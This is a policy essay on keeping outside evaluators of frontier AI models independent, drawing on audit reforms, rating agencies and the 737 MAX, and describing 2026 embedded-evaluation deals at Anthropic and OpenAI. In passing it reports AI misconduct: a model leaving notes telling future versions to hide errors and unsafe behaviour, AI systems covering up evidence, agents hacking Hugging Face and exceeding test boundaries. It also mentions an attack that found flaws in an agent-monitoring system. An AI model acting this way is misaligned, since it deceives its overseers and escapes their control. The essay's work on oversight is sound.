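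Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report false readings, and the share of false readings fell to roughly 5 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where they were assigned and checked, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. The research network J-PAL, in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, describes this as a cut of 28 per cent. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped.

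Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour at the plants with most reason to fear punishment. More honest AI risk assessments are therefore unlikely to achieve much if the regulator never acts on a bad one.

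### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues cannot attribute the results to any one of the four changes, because they introduced all four together and had too few plants to test each separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor business even when someone rechecks the readings. And a plant can bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings.

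The evidence for two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised someone might check those too. The researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus or these recent checks, so something else could explain the changes.

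A reform in Italy gives better evidence about the effect of assignment alone. Until 2011, Italian mayors chose the auditors who examined their towns' budgets, but a new law replaced this with random selection. The law's other provisions took effect immediately, but each town kept its existing auditor until that auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Researchers could therefore compare towns that already had a randomly selected auditor with towns still waiting for one.

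Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly selected auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was largest where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture by the mayor, as one would expect if independence caused it. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a lottery that ignored competence would lose some of the benefit. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audit reports, but the study suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party helps on its own.

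### Rating agencies paid by issuers

A credit rating is a judgement about an uncertain future event, which makes it closer to a probabilistic risk assessment than a pollution reading is. A company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. The agency therefore has a reason to give high ratings, even though it is a separate firm with a reputation to protect.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that found signs of bias. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of loans). The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed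 more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The two agencies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern resembles the one among German banks, which understated risk most where that saved them the most capital.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings in advance. An agency that already has its fee loses less by giving a low rating. But the issuer can still take its next bond to a competitor, so paying in advance does little to reduce the agency's fear of losing future work.

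### Delegated safety checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to do some of the safety checks on Boeing aircraft on its behalf. This gives the FAA the help of engineers who know the aircraft well. The arrangement was long established when two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, contributed to both crashes.

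In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's system did not ensure that the authorised employees were independent enough. FAA engineers struggled to do their own certification work while supervising Boeing's, and the office overseeing the company had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

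According to Business Jet Traveler's account of a congressional investigation, at least one authorised employee had seen part of the problem and raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016. This person did not pass the concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed the crashes not only on delegation but also on design flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and poor management at both Boeing and the FAA.

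The FAA has twice accused Boeing of pressuring the authorised employees. In 2020 it alleged that managers had threatened to replace people unless they inspected aircraft faster, and had refused to interview a manager for a promotion after that manager reported undue pressure. It proposed a fine of $1.25 million (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers*, 2020). In 2025 it alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised colleague to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. It proposed fines of about $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, though this sum, like the 2020 fine, is a small fraction of the price of a single 737 MAX.

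The same thing could happen to a developer's own staff if they write its risk assessments. They should be able to take a concern directly to the regulator, and the law should protect their jobs and promotions if they do.

### How large a penalty has to be

An invented example shows why small fines do so little. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client, and an adverse finding carries a 50 per cent chance of losing the next five years' fees. Honesty then costs the auditor an average of 0.5 × $5 million, or $2.5 million. A false report avoids that loss but carries some chance of a penalty. For honesty to pay, the following must hold:

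chance of being caught × penalty > chance of losing the contract × fees lost

The penalty must be more than $50 million if the regulator catches 5 per cent of false reports, but only more than $5 million if it catches 50 per cent. The last column of the table shows the effect of a rule that cuts the auditor's chance of losing its contract to 5 per cent.

| False reports caught | Penalty needed with a 50% chance of losing the contract | Penalty needed with a 5% chance |
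|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 20% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $0.5 million |

A small evaluator with $3 million in the bank cannot pay a $5 million fine, let alone a $50 million one, so threatening it with more than it has adds little. If its contract were protected, a fine it could afford would be enough to deter false reports, even if the regulator caught only one in ten.

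The example assumes that the auditor cares only about money, but many auditors also care about doing the work properly. It also assumes that the regulator can recognise a false report by checking it. The regulator in Gujarat could, because a second team measured the same chimney a few days later. An AI regulator could similarly keep a copy of the model and have someone repeat a test on it. But estimates of attackers' intentions are hard to check, and no fine is large enough to deter an auditor whose chance of being caught is close to zero. For such judgements, the regulator has to rely on removing the auditor's reason to distort them.

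### The position of AI evaluators

Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, and most of their work depends on the goodwill of a few developers. According to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, companies tend to find evaluators through reputation and personal contacts. Fathom also notes that many evaluators do other business with companies whose systems they might assess, and that the field has no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest.

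Refusing payment makes an evaluator only partly independent of developers. METR has said that it takes no money from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A developer can still punish an unpaid evaluator by withdrawing access to unreleased models, because the evaluator cannot assess them without it.

An evaluator with few clients depends more on each one. Suppose the auditor in the example works for four developers, each paying $1 million a year, and a damaging report on one also creates a 25 per cent chance that the other three will drop the auditor. The expected loss from reporting honestly rises from $2.5 million to $6.25 million. A small market can also encourage honesty, since everyone will hear about an evaluator's bad work. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument, but they think recent American experience shows that reputation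 is not enough without oversight. Reputation is an even weaker check on estimates of very rare events, because decades may pass before a wrong estimate is proved wrong.

METR's founder previously worked at OpenAI, and many nonprofits in the field get money from the same few philanthropic funders. Two evaluators with no financial link to a developer may still share a donor, a former employer and a set of assumptions.

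Evaluators who work inside a company also face social pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that embedded auditors make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Some psychologists go further and argue that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while embedded evaluators may spend months with the people they are assessing.

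### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Six days after Amodei's proposal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask all frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators, on at least these conditions:

- Developers do not own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and do not make its payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
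- Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact text only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Evaluators are safe from retaliation, including lawsuits, and have funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
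- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

Some signatories lead organisations that could be hired as embedded evaluators, so they have an interest in the idea, but they also have experience of what goes wrong. The list includes Henry Papadatos, Robert Trager and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the papers led by Touzet, Thurnherr and Koessler. The overlap illustrates how few people work on these questions and is not a sign of bias.

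The conditions cover most of the ways a developer can influence an evaluator. The largest gap is selection, because a developer could meet every condition and still pick the evaluators it expected to be most lenient. The evidence from Italy suggests that this matters, and plants in Gujarat had exploited the same freedom for years.

The condition on payment is also too narrow by itself. In the invented example, the auditor's fee does not depend on its findings, yet reporting honestly costs it $2.5 million because the client might not hire it again. The forum's call for secure funding would deal with this, but the letter does not specify who would provide the money.

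The signatories also don't ask for anyone to recheck the evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Having several evaluators would help if two of them tested the same thing, but if a developer gives biological risks to one and cyber risks to another, neither will notice the other's mistakes. The developer should therefore have to let a second team repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests. The regulator would choose the sample without warning.

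The 737 MAX also suggests that an evaluator who finds a serious danger should be able to tell the regulator the same day. The signatories want evaluators to have direct access to the company's board and the right to publish, but they do not specifically mention the regulator. Publication can take months, and a board may share the managers' wish to release a model.

Redaction is harder to settle. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, as Krywko reports. Some redaction is necessary, because a report on biological risks could contain instructions that should not be public. A fair compromise would be to give the regulator the full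 text and have the developer publish a reason for each cut, so that an official could check whether a cut attributed to security was made to hide something embarrassing.

### Comparing the remedies

Having the regulator assign the evaluator is the remedy with the strongest evidence, but it is also the hardest to apply in a small field. If six organisations can assess biological risks and four of them do business with the developer, only two remain in the draw. Given the Italian finding on expertise, the regulator should limit the draw to competent evaluators, and accept a minor conflict that it has disclosed rather than appoint someone who cannot do the work. Assignments should also last longer than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier model would.

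Random assignment also stops a regulator that favours the industry from choosing a lenient evaluator. In 2015, after the experiment, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so officials have no say in who audits a given plant. An AI regulator could publish its list of qualified evaluators and draw from it at random.

A pooled levy complements assignment. Developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the regulator pays evaluators from it. If ten reviews a year cost $2 million each and five developers share the bill equally, each pays $4 million whether or not it likes the results. The fee must cover the full cost of the work, or evaluators will cut corners, as the auditors in Gujarat did for 24,000 rupees. A levy without assignment achieves much less, because a developer that can choose its evaluators can still reward lenient ones with more work.

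Rotation has a poor record when the client chooses the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because a plant could hire another lenient auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotating AI evaluators would also discard their knowledge of a complicated system every few years. A better version is a fixed term of perhaps three years that the developer can neither end early nor renew. The developer then cannot use dismissal or renewal to influence the evaluator, although the evaluator may still want work from the developer's competitors.

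Cooling-off periods address personal ties by requiring people to wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the Italian study tested them. The argument for them is that an evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, whoever pays their current salary. However, they shrink the pool of evaluators, because so many specialists have worked for developers. Regulators could be strict about evaluators joining a developer they have just assessed and more relaxed about developers' former employees becoming evaluators. It may be enough to bar those former employees from reviewing their own work.

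Accreditation mainly helps clients and regulators identify competent firms. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, told Fathom that he would build it before any other infrastructure, because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. Accreditation did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, where they all held certificates and the board seldom read their reports closely. Still, the threat of losing accreditation could be more useful to an AI regulator than the threat of a fine. The evaluator with four clients and $3 million in the bank would lose $20 million in fees over five years if it lost its accreditation.

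Legal liability is harder to apply to a probability than to a fact. If an evaluator puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and the disaster then happens, the estimate may have been careless, or it may have been sound, since unlikely events sometimes happen. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a report chapter by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites one commenter's view that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would push evaluators away from the estimates that a PRA needs. Fathom adds that open-ended liability discourages new evaluators. The law could instead make evaluators liable for provable misconduct, such as claiming to have run a test they skipped or hiding a result, and protect estimates made in good faith with written reasons.

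A public register would be the cheapest of these remedies. For each assessment, it could list who selected the evaluator, who paid and how much, what other business the evaluator had with the developer, which former employees of the developer took part, and how much text the developer removed. A developer could disclose all of this and still choose a friendly evaluator every time, so disclosure alone would not make evaluators independent. But if the register also recorded every contract that ended early, with each side's explanation, developers would find it harder to drop an evaluator quietly after an unfavorable report. The regulator could start collecting this information before it had the power to assign evaluators.

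## Giving outside assessors access to models, records and staff

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer can judge only what the developer lets it see. A finished model is the easiest thing to show, but most of the evidence for a risk estimate is in training records, logs of how the company uses its own models, and what its staff know. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access to some of this material, on quite different terms.

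### What each part of an estimate needs

Tests of a finished model mainly show what it can do. They show little about whether the developer's safeguards will work in practice, whether someone could steal the model, or what it does when the company's own staff use it.

Some harms would also begin with the model rather than with a malicious user. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) covers models that try to subvert their developers, for instance by evading controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims confidently before continuing: training did not reward subversion, strong tests did not elicit it, no model attempted it during internal use, and someone would detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with access only to the finished model can check little beyond the claim about tests.

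| What the assessor has to estimate | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a dangerous ability | The finished model, with and without its safeguards |
| Whether training encouraged bad behaviour | Checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data, and records of which answers earned rewards |
| Whether the model has already misbehaved | Incident logs and transcripts of its work inside the company |
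| Whether anyone would notice | Monitoring records, including what the monitors cover and how staff respond to alerts |
| Whether someone could steal or misuse the model | Security arrangements and the results of attempts to break them |
| What the records leave out | Conversations with staff |

Access to checkpoints matters because a model can misbehave during training and seem fine at the end. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model might see no sign of this.

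Talking to staff can change a risk estimate as much as testing a model can. Suppose a company's monitors catch 90 per cent of harmful actions by its AI agents, so an assessor puts the chance of missing one at 10 per cent. An engineer then mentions that one team's agents, which do a fifth of the work, run outside the monitoring system. If harmful actions are equally common there, the company misses 28 per cent of them, and any estimate that depends on this factor nearly triples. The assessor would struggle to learn this from the monitoring records, because they cover only monitored agents.

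An assessor also has to know how the company produces its logs, as well as what is in them. In October 2026 METR warned, in a post listed among its *Updates*, that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wanted developers to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this case shows the need for deeper access, since tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model is hard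 to dispute. For example, assessors can't question a model to find out whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

Developers widened outside assessors' access over about a year to early 2026. In 2025, outside testers such as Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute received early copies of models, but in at least one case they could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). METR (2025) saw more when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report, including unredacted drafts and non-public evidence obtained in writing and in conversation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

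A reviewer can sometimes show that an argument is weak without working inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey the report cited, such as the sample size. The reviewers would need much more of the underlying evidence to replace the company's estimate with their own.

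### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those its own risk assessment teams use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and dispute the reason.

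METR was then the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. In the bottom tier, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic had also named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would rule out an evaluator that has significant other business of this kind with the company it evaluates.

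On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators and linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of these resources, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

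| Evaluator | Team and duration | Scope | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, no end date reported | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | METR publishes without approval, and Anthropic may request cuts in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material |
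| METR at OpenAI | No team size or duration reported | Misbehaviour in one large training run | No specific arrangement reported | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, no team size reported | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI provides for context | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request cuts and bars results on internal-only models |
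| Goodfire at OpenAI | No team size or duration reported | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Goodfire works with OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, and Goodfire publishes some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access OpenAI gives Apollo under "scoped rules". Apollo receives the relevant code and data, along with training results that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

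METR's first task at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and decide what to look for. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a wider survey. A second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

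Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an evaluator's limits. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can ask for more access, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will act more like a consultant, mainly helping OpenAI's researchers improve their systems.

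Anthropic's arrangement starts with broad access and lists exceptions, while OpenAI and each evaluator start by agreeing on a scope. The difference matters because assessors can't ask for records they don't know exist. In the monitoring example, an assessor with broad access might meet the engineer by chance, but one with an agreed scope would have to suspect the gap first.

### The dispute over employee-like access

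In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Several safety researchers said the November terms fell far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow, only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

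Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but said that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each evaluator and had the final say over much of what they investigated.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dismissed the three ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors.

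OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators would get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. The company also said evaluators could ask to speak to more employees.

The argument resumed in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI now considered the evaluation's scope to be limited to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access while negotiations were still under way. Chen said that evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with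 transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Even Transluce, which agreed to OpenAI's terms, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can fairly answer that this is a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Whether the current access is sufficient depends on the claim being assessed. Six weeks may be long enough to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good, but assessors cannot establish from part of one training run that no model has attempted subversion anywhere in the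 company.

### What six days on site allowed

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three worked eight hours on each of those days and spent one minute per transcript, they could have read at most 8,640 transcripts, with no time left to interview anyone or think about what they had read.

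The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details.

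AI agents can search a large archive much faster than people can, and a researcher can check anything they flag. It is harder to notice what they have missed, and a second agent with the same weaknesses may miss it too. Reading a random sample by hand avoids this problem but can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If an assessor reads 3,000 transcripts from an archive of a million and finds no misbehaviour, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 transcripts in the whole archive.

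A short visit works better when the question is narrow. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. One example was enough to show that a weakness existed. Investigators who want to know why an incident happened, or how often something similar occurs, need to see far more. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them over four months, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face team, but Apollo is also trying to answer broader questions.

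### Meeting the developer's case for limits

Developers have some good reasons to restrict access. A thief could steal a model or its training code through anyone able to copy it, and evaluators are targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

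A secure room or a locked-down computer on the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft because the evaluator never takes the files away. Apollo will work on OpenAI's equipment, and Transluce will use devices on site. These arrangements can also protect trade secrets. American nuclear peer reviews use them for this purpose, and a plant owner may not withhold a secret document from reviewers altogether. AI developers could adopt the same rule. OpenAI, however, may withhold intellectual property from Apollo, which could hide the training methods that Apollo needs to examine.

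Vetting assessors is another reasonable precaution. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could use that power to exclude a persistent critic, so it should have to give a written reason for each rejection. A public body could clear evaluators a single time for all developers, which would also save time.

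Giving outside assessors access takes money and the time of busy engineers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants companies to match the timing and depth of outside assessments to the risk and the type of model. This is sensible because a minor update does not justify a six-person team. But the time needed to answer assessors' questions is easy to exaggerate. If each of six assessors takes up an hour of an employee's time every day, the total is less than one full-time post, though those hours may come from the few people the company can least spare.

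Employees may be mistaken or repeat rumours, so Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In the monitoring example, Apollo would either find records showing that a fifth of the agents ran unmonitored or ask OpenAI to confirm it.

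Attestation protects the company from gossip and gives outsiders a definite statement to hold it accountable for if that statement proves false. But it also lets the company delay an awkward finding. If readers learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, they cannot tell whether the matter was trivial. A deadline for each request would help, as would a rule that the regulator sees every statement the company refuses to confirm.

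Redactions do less damage when the evaluator can explain how they affect its findings. METR stated at the top of its report on the four developers that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Apollo and Transluce have secured similar rights to tell readers how OpenAI's redactions affect their findings. An evaluator that produces a risk estimate could publish the figure with and without the redacted evidence. If the estimate were 1 in 1,000 on the public evidence alone and 1 in 20,000 with the redacted evidence included, readers would know that most of the reassurance depends on evidence they cannot check.

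Transluce faces a more serious restriction, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may come from these models, long before any public release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act, but this committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing. OpenAI could let Transluce publish such results after a fixed delay, or in a form that does not reveal what the unreleased model can do.

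### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The two are similar in their daily work. METR's staff have desks, see confidential records and can follow a problem over time, and managers cannot prepare for them as they could for an annual visit.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank supervision is unfavorable to Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice, while six people at a frontier developer would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He expects the six to find real problems in the areas they reach but to leave other areas unexamined. The Hugging Face investigators relied on AI agents, which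 supports his worry about the volume of documents.

METR differs from bank examiners more in authority than in numbers. A bank examiner works for a public body with legal power over the bank, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order it to do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. METR can tell the public what it finds, which is an advantage over an examiner who reports only to a supervisor.

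The German supervisors in Behn and colleagues' study had legal powers but did not stop banks from understating their risks. METR will have fewer people, no settled standard to apply and no record of defaults to compare with Anthropic's estimates. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford a larger team, but Anthropic decides how many METR staff to admit.

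## Reviewing a finished risk assessment

Even with good access, a reviewer faces a document whose authors know the model better and have had longer to prepare their case. Reading it through and asking whether it sounds convincing is a poor way to find mistakes. A reviewer will find more by working through a fixed series of checks:

1. Compare the assessment's scope with what the standard requires.
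2. Look for scenarios that the assessor left out.
3. Trace each number to the evidence for it.
4. Test whether the safeguards could fail together.
5. Vary the inputs to find out which ones matter most.
6. Calculate the total again without the assessor's spreadsheet.
7. Record every disagreement, including those that the assessor later resolves.

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The reviews show what reviewers can find with several of these checks, and which checks they cannot yet carry out.

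### Scope and missing scenarios

A risk assessment can reach a broader conclusion than its evidence supports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified two gaps in this argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for all other fields without justifying this, and it considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

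A scenario can also drop out of an assessment between editions. Anthropic's 2025 argument that its models would not sabotage research at other AI companies included the explicit condition that no other major developer used Claude at scale. The 2026 version omitted this condition, and METR asked Anthropic to put it back. A reviewer can catch such omissions by comparing the new assessment with the old one line by line.

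Scenarios the assessor missed are harder to find. Reviewers should write their own list of routes to harm before they open the assessor's, because it is hard to think of what is missing while reading a long, orderly list. It also helps if the assessor has to argue that the list is sufficient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims. One is that the company has considered enough threats, which a reviewer can refute with a good counterexample.

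### Tracing numbers to their evidence

Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 largely on a survey of 16 of its staff. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them thought so.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, pointed out that five of them had originally thought otherwise. Three had called it likely and two had said it was already possible. METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. Two months later, after seeing the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been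 answering a different question, but METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The corrected result is 15 out of 15 with one answer missing, which barely changes the finding. The other problems METR found in the survey matter more. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so all of them could have thought there was a 40 per cent chance and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed it. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a high risk, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question and gave an answer that implied too low a risk.

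METR repeated a mistake in its March review and corrected it in its May review because by then it had access to the underlying material. A reviewer should therefore ask for the original responses, test results or logs behind any important number. Even in May, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five.

The evidence may also measure something different from what the assessment needs. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a test. An attacker who can make 50 attempts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, has a 39 per cent chance of getting through at least once. An assessor who uses 1 per cent as the attacker's overall chance of success is therefore wrong, even though the figure matches the test result.

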